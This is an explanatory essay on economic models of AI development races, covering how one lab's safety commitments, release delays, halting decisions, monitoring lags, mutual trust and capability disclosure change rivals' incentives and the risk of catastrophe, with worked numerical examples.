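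In the made-up race, each percentage point by which the leader slows near the simultaneous equilibrium leads the follower to slow by 0.375 points. The follower benefits from the leader's whole slowdown, while the leader benefits only from the follower's smaller one, so the leader's gain starts at 0.375 times the follower's. As the leader slows further, it also gives up more of its own chance of winning, so its gain becomes a smaller fraction of the follower's.

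Both firms would rather have a commitment than none, but each would rather the other made it. Suppose each has one chance to lock in 12.5 percent, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. In one equilibrium, each firm commits with a probability of about 0.61, so there is a 15 percent chance that neither does. If they can delay the decision, both may hold out longer.

The imbalance can be much larger when firms compete over release dates. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two firms whose AI models improve with development time, but the first to release takes a larger share of the market. Qi argues that voluntary safety commitments can sustain a delay in release if rivals can observe them and detect violations.

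If the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market and the second gets 30 percent, each firm tries to release just before the other. This continues until the release is so early that 70 percent of the market is worth no more than 30 percent of M, the value of the whole market at the release date a monopolist would choose. The whole market is then worth only 0.43M, so two firms that release together get 0.21M each.

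Suppose one firm binds itself not to release before the monopolist's date. Its rival no longer has to hurry and releases just before that date. The rival gets nearly 0.7M and the firm that made the promise gets 0.3M. Both gain, and users get better-developed models, but most of the benefit goes to the firm that promised nothing. In standard models of this kind, only one firm releases early while the other waits, and both earn 0.3M, so a firm would gain nothing by promising to wait.

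This may be part of why AI companies ask for regulation while racing. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A common rule also settles who goes first. The paper argues that a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed could be worthwhile because it encourages private competitors to be more careful. A government would be well placed to move first, since it has less reason than a company to mind if others gain more from the move.

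### When caution makes rivals go faster

In the made-up race a small slowdown by one firm makes its rivals slow down, however many there are. Gan's model has no such guarantee. A lab that survives has a basic value B, and one of the N labs also wins a prize Π. If the labs start out level and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when Π/B is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times the basic value, with four labs more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen.

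When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, which favours caution, and a larger prize strengthens this effect. But with three or more labs, the slowdown also moves each rival's chance of winning closer to one half. A month's head start changes that chance the most when it is near one half, so this favours speed.

The two models differ in where the danger comes from. In the made-up race, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a lab has less reason to beat a safer rival. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger whoever wins, so this reason to care who wins disappears. Gan's assumption is more plausible for accidents during development, because a lab's unreleased system can escape or fail even if that lab doesn't win the race. The winner-only assumption fits better if the main danger comes from deploying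 the first AGI.

Gan's main scenario, with three labs and a prize (Π) three times the basic value (B), is exactly on the boundary, so rivals ignore a slight slowdown but respond to a large one. Gan reports the two rivals' responses and the resulting risk. The payoffs in the table below, in units of B, come from putting those figures into the model's payoff formula. The formula multiplies the chance of survival, a discount for late arrival, and the expected value of the company, Πp + B, where p is the lab's chance of winning the prize.

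| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk of catastrophe | Restrained lab's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |

A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 10 percent loses almost no expected value, because better odds of survival nearly make up for worse odds of winning. Each rival's expected value rises by about 40 percent. If the lab nearly stops research, its own expected value falls by a fifth and its rivals' more than doubles. The 0.06 percent share would be best for the three labs jointly, and a rule holding all of them to it would reduce the risk to 6 percent. One lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of that reduction.

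These figures depend on a scenario in which racing is extremely dangerous. They suggest that considerable restraint could be worthwhile for a developer even if its rivals barely respond, provided it believes the risk is that high. At lower risk, restraint would improve the chance of survival by less, so it would offset less of the reduced chance of winning the race.

Which firm is cautious may also matter. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists behind the AGI race model, competitors push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none may survive. They all choose the same level in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. Adding players makes the outcome less reckless, the opposite of the result in the AGI race model. If the danger does work like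 an unknown threshold, persuading the least careful developer to be more careful would matter more than another promise from one that was already careful.

### When firms can keep adjusting

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms decide only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, where full development speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and the rate of disaster rises or stays the same as that gap grows.

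A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, so if both advance together at full speed, profits grow at α − β. If both hold to the pace of safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Starting level at the safety threshold, the firms jointly prefer the slower pace when

effective hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as bad as it is in the model. The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by going slowly. Even if both firms prefer that they both go slowly, either may still speed up, because a firm that speeds up alone keeps all of α.

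When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When the hazard is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Under restraint, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leading firm chooses how far ahead to stop, then waits until either its rival or safety research catches up.

Firms in this model make no binding promises. A leader can pause because it sees its rival's progress, and it can resume whenever it likes. An early commitment would be most useful at intermediate hazard, where it could help both firms settle on restraint. At low hazard a rival would keep racing despite the commitment, and at high hazard both firms have enough reason to hold back without one. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour restraint.

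### Laggards who cut corners

A rival's response also depends on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state gains knowledge at random over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can either wait or deploy a version of the technology. More capable versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

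If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners, because a reckless attempt is its best chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race who can still win, but only by cheating. The leader may then take more risks too. In this case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

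The result implies that a leader's pause, by changing the gap between the two sides, could raise or lower the risk. Between bitter enemies, a pause might be more dangerous than no pause if it lets a distant laggard get close, but could be safer if it lets a close laggard draw level. With less hostility, a laggard is harmless while it is far behind, and helping it catch up adds to the risk. Stafford and colleagues had states in mind, and "enmity" in their model means how badly each side wants to stop the other from winning. It is probably weaker between two American companies than between the United States and China, though perhaps not between some of the companies' founders.

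Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the danger, because states respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have thought too risky. Firms respond similarly in the made-up two-firm race. If a safety discovery halves the danger, so that a firm spending share s on speed causes a catastrophe with probability s/2, both firms double their speed share from 20 to 40 percent, and the risk stays at 20 percent. Further discoveries reduce the risk only once both firms are spending everything on speed.

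In the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety improvements are more reliable between bitter enemies for a similar reason. Such enemies are more likely to be using the riskiest versions already, in which case they cannot switch to anything riskier.

In Gan's calibration, labs offset only part of a safety gain by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed. But they speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. A developer that commits to sharing its safety research should therefore expect rivals to use some of it to go faster, an opportunity that a commitment to slow down does not give them.

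### Rushing to deploy, or letting a rival go first

A firm that delays deployment also leaves its rival to find out whether the technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or later. Deploying now wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can still withdraw an unsafe system afterwards. A firm that waits can test its system, but the tests may give the wrong result. Because developers build their systems in similar ways, one firm's system is more likely to be unsafe if the other's is.

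If testing is perfect and an untested launch loses money on average, the firms would do best together if both waited, but competition can still lead both to deploy immediately. An early lead matters most when both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise the rival drops out anyway. Both systems are more likely to be safe when they are similar. If each has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time when the risks are independent and 80 percent of the time when the risks are identical.

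Sometimes rushing to deploy is the only equilibrium. A rival would then deploy early even if it knew the other firm would wait, so a promise to wait would only cede the market to the rival. In other cases, waiting together is also an equilibrium, and each firm rushes only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to fear of missing out. A visible commitment to wait should work well in these cases because it removes the rival's only reason to hurry.

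When tests are poor and the two systems are very similar, firms can have the opposite problem and wait too long. Each firm then learns more from its rival's launch than from its own tests, so each has reason to let the other go first. They would do best jointly if both deployed early, but at most one does. A firm that promises to wait may push its rival into deploying, because the rival no longer has anyone to learn from. The promise might look responsible while letting the firm learn from its rival's launch without taking the risk itself.

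Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the chance that the technology is unsafe is low. When the chance is higher, there is too little early deployment to maximize their joint profit, and when it is very high, both firms wait whether or not they compete. Even where more early deployment would raise joint profit, society may prefer that neither firm deploys early if a catastrophe would harm it enough. The option of learning from a launch also depends on being able to reverse it, and a rival's escaped or stolen model would be hard to withdraw.

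### The price of promising early

A firm that commits before its rivals also commits before it knows much about the systems it will build. Suppose the technology in the made-up race is equally likely to turn out half as dangerous as expected or twice as dangerous. Both firms will learn which before the follower chooses its speed share, but the leader must fix its own now.

If the leader picks 12.5 percent, it will be needlessly slow in the first case and reckless in the second, and its expected payoff is 0.18. The best fixed share, about 9 percent, raises that to 0.19, but the leader would get 0.20 by staying flexible instead of committing. The commitment is worth making when there is less uncertainty. If the danger will be either 0.8 or 1.25 times what the leader expects, fixing the share at 12.5 percent gives it about 0.22.

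The leader can avoid most of this trade-off by promising a level of risk instead of a speed. Suppose it promises to keep the chance of catastrophe if it wins to at most 12.5 percent. It then goes faster if the technology proves safer and slower if it proves more dangerous, and earns 0.22 in either case. But rivals can check chip counts or release dates more easily than a risk estimate, and a developer that makes its own estimates can relax the promise by revising them. The more a commitment adapts to new evidence, the more its value depends on someone outside the company judging that evidence.

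Qi's analysis of compulsory delays suggests another way a rigid promise can go wrong. If a firm must wait a fixed period after declaring a model finished, and can't improve the model during that time, it makes that declaration earlier. The release date may not change, and the released model is worse. A company that promised a fixed testing period before every release would also be tempted to declare its models finished earlier, unless it could use the period to fix what the tests found.

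People who study how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another worry about a more general hazard, the commitment race. Two parties dividing 10 units of something are like Schelling's house buyer and seller. If one visibly commits to taking 7, the other does best to accept 3. Each therefore wants to commit first, ideally before finding out whether the other already has, since finding out that it has would be a reason to give in. This pushes both to commit before thinking the matter through, and if both demand 7, neither gets anything.

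One answer is that a sensible party need not give in so easily. If it thinks 5 is fair, it can accept a demand for 7 with probability just under 5/7. The other side then expects slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by demanding more. This works if the opponent foresees the policy and adjusts to it. But if the opponent has already committed to its demand, perhaps expecting everyone else to adjust, it won't change the demand, and each refusal leaves both sides worse off. There is no agreed solution, although people usually manage to bargain with the help of norms about fairness and keeping one's word.

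The argument applies less to promises of caution than it might seem. When one firm's caution makes its rivals more cautious, the firm that commits second gains more, so the usual problem is that every firm waits. Firms rush to commit first when their choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that one firm's speed leads its rivals to slow down, and in those races they gain by committing to speed. A developer might sign non-cancellable data centre contracts, hoping that rivals will see them and hold back. If two developers do this at the same time, each is committed to a race that it expected the other to leave.

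## Models of AI races: stopping first when rivals learn of it late

Halting development for good is about the strongest safety commitment a developer could make. But if its rivals take months to learn of the halt, they keep advancing in the meantime, taking its customers and leaving everyone exposed to a disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how such delays affect two firms that may both want the race to end. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic took roughly that position in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.

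### Where the race ends if everyone can see

The two firms develop AI at the same steady speed until each stops for good, so a firm's level of technology equals the time it has spent developing. Its profits rise with its own level and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits permanently. The disaster rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced firm's level. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

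Suppose a firm knew that its rival would never advance further. A little more development would raise the firm's profits by some percentage but would also risk losing them all. Continuing would be worthwhile as long as the percentage gain from its own progress exceeded the added chance of disaster. If the danger grows faster than the gains, two firms advancing side by side eventually reach a level where the two are equal. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond this level if each sees immediately when the other stops.

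The proof uses backward induction, which works out the last decision first. Suppose both firms have reached the cap. If one stops there, the other has a rival that will never advance again, so it does best to stop too. Each firm can therefore end the race at once by stopping. Even in the best case for continuing, where its rival advances no further, the extra profit wouldn't justify the risk. So both firms stop at the cap if they haven't stopped already. The argument extends to any number of firms. With three, a firm that stops at the cap leaves two others, which then stop for the same reasons.

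Perfect observation ensures that the race ends, but competition can raise the cap to a very dangerous level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology improves. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always get equal shares, both stop at a technology level of 1.0, when the disaster rate reaches 0.3. The total chance of disaster by then is 22 percent. If being ahead wins a larger share, each firm gains more from its own progress, and moderate competition raises the cap to 3.5. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to that level, and the total chance of disaster by then is 78 percent.

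### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news is always true, though it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. It arrives at a detection rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh's main worked example uses four other rates, which are easiest to read as annual:

- r = 0.1 is the discount rate, at which future profits lose value to the firm.
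- λ = 1 is the disaster rate while either firm continues, so the average wait for a disaster is one year.
- α = 0.5 is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits.
- β = 0.25 is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them.

A firm at level tᵢ with a rival at level tⱼ earns profits proportional to e^(αtᵢ − βtⱼ). Because λ is greater than α, a firm whose rival has stopped always does best to stop too, and the cap is at the start. With full observation both firms would stop immediately, so any further development in this example results from slow detection.

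A stream of profits that shrinks at rate x, after allowing for discounting and risk, is worth 1/x years of current profit. If both firms stop now, only discounting reduces the value of their future profits, so each firm's stream is worth 1/r, or 10 years of profit. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but the danger never ends:

value of racing = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18

If a firm stops and its rival never finds out, the firm gives up its own growth, while the danger and the rival's progress continue:

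value of stopping unseen = 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74

A firm that stops first begins in this exposed position, but reaches safety if its rival hears the news in time and stops as well:

value of stopping first = 0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35)

The fraction combines the chance that the rival finds out before a disaster with the value that the firm loses during the wait. Setting the result equal to 1.18, the value of racing, gives the threshold detection rate:

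ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

Below this rate, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop does better by racing too, so racing forever is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes ruin possible but not inevitable. Above this rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, unless a disaster comes first.

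The threshold corresponds to an average lag of 15 years, in a race that would end in disaster after one year on average. A firm that stopped under these conditions would have only a one in sixteen chance of its rival finding out before a disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth 10 years of profit, while a continued race is worth only 1.18 years.

These numbers are extreme, but the threshold doesn't depend on the danger being so high. It stays at 15 years if λ, α and β are all divided by ten. It is more sensitive to how closely the gains from development match the danger. If α were 0.9 and β 0.05, with λ still at 1, the threshold rate would be 0.6, so racing forever would be an equilibrium whenever the average lag exceeded 20 months.

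A higher β lowers the threshold, so stopping first is more attractive when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. A firm that stops first suffers this damage only until the rival finds out, rather than forever, as it would if it always raced.

Even a well-hidden halt would probably become obvious within 15 years, as the developer's models fell further behind. A delay in learning of a halt is therefore unlikely by itself to keep two firms like those in the main example racing forever, provided each is sure that the other would stop once it found out.

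### The advantage of stopping second

Here too, each firm would rather its rival committed first. The second firm to stop gains a lead while the first firm's technology stands still, and it knows that the danger will end when it stops. Each may therefore hold out, hoping the other will stop first, which economists call a war of attrition. Waiting adds to the danger here because the waiting firm keeps developing, whereas in the deployment model of Choi and colleagues it holds back its own product.

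Fast detection limits how long both firms can hold out. Suppose ω is 100, so that a firm learns its rival has stopped after about four days on average. Stopping first is worth 9.88 years of profit. If the rival has already stopped at the same level, continuing until the news arrives is worth 9.95, so the advantage of being second is about 0.07 years of profit. While both hold out, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 years of profit per year. The advantage therefore justifies only about four days of joint delay, roughly the same as the average lag.

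Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot (how far the leading firm goes beyond the cap) is at most a constant multiple of the average lag. The guarantee is loose, partly because it covers every equilibrium and a wide range of profit functions. With the example's numbers, it applies only when the average lag is below about 20 days. Even at a lag of four days, it allows an expected overshoot of about nine weeks. For lags between 20 days and 15 years, the race in the example must end, but the guarantee does not limit how late.

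### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if stopping were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may be a committed type that never stops, whatever its incentives. They call such a firm "crazy", though it might behave this way because its founders think the danger is imaginary. Each firm is ordinary with probability p, independently of the other, and neither knows its rival's type. The odds that a rival is ordinary are p/(1 − p), so a 20 percent chance corresponds to odds of 0.25.

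Ordinary firms can end the race in two ways, which require different amounts of trust. One firm can stop first and rely on its rival to follow when the news arrives, or both can stop on a date when each expects the other to stop, without waiting for news. The calculations below use a detection rate of 0.5, which means an average lag of two years.

At that rate, stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is ordinary and 0.74 if it never stops. Racing is worth 1.18 in both cases, as long as the rival also races until it hears of a stop. Stopping first therefore gains 2.07 against an ordinary rival and loses 0.44 against a committed racer. It pays when

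odds that the rival is ordinary ≥ 0.436/2.067 ≈ 0.211

Stopping together is worth the full 10 if the rival is ordinary, because the danger ends immediately. But when the date arrives, each firm is tempted to keep developing and stop only once it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is ordinary, this plan is worth

1/(ω + 0.6) + 10 × ω/(ω + 0.6) ≈ 5.45

The 0.6 is r + λ − α, the rate at which the firm's prospects shrink while it develops alone. The first term is the value of profits before the proof arrives, and the second is the value of stopping safely afterwards. Against an ordinary rival, waiting for proof therefore costs 4.55. Against a committed racer, it saves the firm from stopping alone, which is worth 0.44. A firm will stop on the date when

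odds that the rival is ordinary ≥ 0.436/4.545 ≈ 0.096

These two thresholds divide firms' beliefs into three zones:

- **Low trust:** When the odds are below 0.096 (a chance of less than 9 percent), every equilibrium has both firms racing forever, even if both happen to be ordinary.
- **Intermediate trust:** When the odds are between 0.096 and 0.211 (9 to 17 percent), ordinary firms may stop together immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Neither firm would stop first to break out of it.
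- **High trust:** When the odds are above 0.211, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would rather stop first. The chance that two ordinary firms never stop is at most (0.211/odds)². At even odds that is about 4 percent.

The bound contains a square because both firms have to hold out. Suppose an ordinary firm has some chance of never being the first to stop. The longer its rival goes without news of a stop, the more the rival must suspect that the firm is either stubborn in this way or committed to racing. If stubbornness is likely enough compared with commitment, the rival prefers to stop first, since a stubborn firm would still follow. Both can therefore hold out forever only if each does so with a probability of at most 0.211/odds, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound.

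Racing is worth so little in the example that a firm will stop first even if it thinks there is an 83 percent chance that its rival will never follow. Stopping first may still achieve little, because trust helps ordinary firms coordinate but does not restrain a developer that won't stop. If each firm has a 17 percent chance of being ordinary, both are ordinary only 3 percent of the time, and in all other cases at least one firm races until disaster. If each has a 50 percent chance, both are ordinary only a quarter of the time.

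### Why faster detection can make matters worse

Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, because an ordinary rival follows sooner. But it raises the trust needed to stop together, because a firm that secretly continues past the agreed date while waiting for proof runs the risk for less time before it knows whether to stop.

| Detection rate | Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first |
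| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.074 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.227 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 0.924 | 0.056 |

Suppose the odds that the rival is ordinary are 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. Ordinary firms can stop together when detection is slow, but not once the detection rate rises above about 0.43 per year (an average lag of 2.3 years), because each firm would then rather wait for proof. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79 per year (an average lag of just under seven months). Between those rates, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Cutting the average lag from three years to one would therefore prevent firms from stopping together without making it worthwhile to stop first.

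Raising the detection rate above the higher threshold doesn't immediately solve the problem. At a detection rate of 2 and odds of 0.09, the bound on the probability that two ordinary firms race forever is still 90 percent. It falls to 30 percent with instant detection.

In this example, though, faster detection does harm only over a narrow range of beliefs, when a firm thinks its rival is between 7 and 12 percent likely to be ordinary (odds of 0.074 to about 0.13). At higher odds, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. At lower odds, ordinary firms could never stop together, so faster detection can't prevent them from doing so. Different profits and dangers would move this range, so the example shows that better monitoring can backfire, but not that it usually would.

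The lower limit of 0.074 applies even when news travels very slowly. Below a detection rate of 0.25, the best way to cheat on a joint stop is to delay briefly rather than wait for proof. The gain from a brief delay doesn't depend on how fast news travels, so firms can stop together with almost no monitoring, as long as each is confident enough that the other will stop on the same date.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that, in its model, monitoring rivals' research slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when a developer might break away and try to win outright.

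A conditional commitment that bound both firms at the same time would avoid much of this difficulty. Neither firm could wait to see the other stop, because neither would stop unless both did. A committed racer would presumably refuse to sign, but the other firm would then learn, before giving anything up, that its rival was committed to racing. Such a commitment would need someone able to enforce it.

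### False reports of a stop

The results above assume that news is never wrong, so a firm must believe a report that its rival has stopped, even if it had been certain that the rival never would. Suppose instead that firms occasionally receive false reports. If each firm is certain that the other will race forever, it will dismiss any report of a stop as an error, as Bagwell's follower would. Stopping first would then earn only 0.74, however quickly the report arrived, and racing forever would be an equilibrium at every detection rate, including rates far above 1/15.

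Doubt about the rival can make the report useful again, as it did in Maggi's model. Suppose a firm hears that its rival has just stopped, expects no further evidence, and thinks that a rival that hasn't stopped never will. With the example's payoffs, the firm does best to stop immediately if it thinks the report is at least 7 percent likely to be true. In less dangerous races, it would need to be more confident. If better evidence might arrive later, the firm is again tempted to wait for proof.

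A gap in releases is weak evidence that a developer has stopped for good. Dismissing its researchers and selling its computing equipment would be more convincing, partly because these steps would make it expensive to start again.

### If firms can start again

Fudenberg and Koh justify treating stopping as permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That may fit a firm that leaves the industry, but a developer that pauses a training run can usually resume it. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume after stopping. In the version where a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, its new technology also earns profits and creates danger only after that lag.

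In this version, firms need to detect a broken promise rather than a stop. Each firm keeps to the pace of safety research until it sees that its rival has gone faster, and then it races. A firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too. The longer the rival takes to notice, the bigger the lead and the more attractive cheating becomes.

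A hypothetical example shows how much the acceptable lag depends on the danger. Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 10 percent a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed, that firms discount the future at 15 percent a year, and that the disaster rate is constant whenever deployed technology is ahead of safety research.

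| Disaster rate when technology is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which joint restraint can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 7.5% a year | 6.3 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy affects restraint most when the danger is just above the level that makes restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company. Such a commitment makes it harder for a firm to cheat unnoticed, which gives its rival less reason to cheat first. The commitment doesn't slow the firm down.

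In this version, shorter lags only help, because neither firm suspects the other of being a committed racer. They make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, since both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Each firm still needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

### More firms, and danger that lasts

The result for full observation holds for any number of firms, but the results on delayed detection and trust cover only two. More rivals would make it riskier to stop first, since any one of them could prolong the danger. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the payoffs stayed the same and a stop worked only if every rival was ordinary. At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm with one rival would need to think that rival at least 17 percent likely to be ordinary before stopping first. With two rivals, each would have to be about 42 percent likely to be ordinary, and with four,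 about 65 percent. The real requirement could be higher, because the firm would have to wait for the last rival to learn that it had stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case of full observation where each active firm adds to the danger. When one firm stops, the race becomes safer for those that continue, which gives them less reason to stop. The cap depends on the disaster rate when only one firm is still developing, so adding firms can raise the danger without lowering the cap.

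The results change most if the danger continues after development ends, for example because someone could steal or misuse powerful models. Stopping then does nothing about the existing danger, so a firm compares the profit from further development with the danger that development would add. In the worked example, the disaster rate is the same at every level of technology, so further development would add no danger. Both firms would race forever, however quickly they learned of each other's decisions and however much they trusted each other.

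## Models of disclosure: what a safety announcement tells rivals about capability

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, joint restraint is easier to keep when firms reveal their internal progress. But revealing progress also shows rivals how strong a developer is. A company that publicly withholds a model because it is dangerous shows competitors that it could build one. They might conclude that they can't catch up, or they might cut corners to try.

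### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

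A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures enmity, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a trailing team usually can't catch up by skimping on safety.

The teams' choices depend on what they know beforehand. Take two teams with e = 1.

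If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and a win is worth s. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/2, so each team chooses that level, or full safety if µ is 2 or more.

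If each team knows only its own capability x, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. It chooses a safety level of s = x/2, up to a maximum of 1.

If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake it by setting its safety just below s − Δ, and will do so whenever s − Δ is above zero, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ. When enmity, e, is lower, the laggard has something to lose from a reckless win, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e.

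When teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster can rise or fall. Suppose µ is 2 and two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20 percent. If each also knows the other's, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 40 percent, because the stronger team doesn't know how far ahead it is. If each knows both, the stronger team can be completely safe and still win.

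Averaging over all possible pairs, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

At high µ, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge because the winner is less likely to take large risks. When teams know only their own capability, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. The chance that both are weak is inversely proportional to the square of µ. When both capabilities are public, a winner takes large risks if the other team is close behind. The chance of that is inversely proportional to µ, so it falls more slowly as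 µ rises.

With enmity at 0.5, public knowledge is safer when µ is below about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge private otherwise. They added that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require. Their model has no agreements, so it includes the harm from openness but not the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh found.

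### When a small lead decides the race

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, however narrow its margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the set-up for two states but let the weaker one sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

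e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 20.

Greater decisiveness (m) usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster is 78 percent when m is 10, 56 percent when m is 5, and zero once m falls to about 2.2.

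If m is 5 and one state leads by 1, the risk is only about 10 percent. The leader is completely safe, and the danger comes from the laggard, which cuts its safety level to 0.34 and wins about one time in six. Disclosure thus makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap and race harder if they discover they are close.

The second effect dominates when races are decisive and enmity is high. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As races become less decisive, evenly matched rivals quickly stop cutting corners on safety. Weak states that know only their own capability change more slowly, because they still worry that a rival is stronger.

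Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research or a new field, and high near the end of a race or in an established field. If so, revealing capabilities is fairly safe early on and becomes more dangerous later. It is hard to say where frontier AI falls. If more computing power reliably produces better models, a small lead in chips may matter a good deal, but an unexpected method could still let a weaker company win.

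Some historical cases fit the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up competing. American officials had no proof of how many missiles existed, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated what a rival only slightly ahead could do. In response, the US government sped up its own delayed programme and put a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik.

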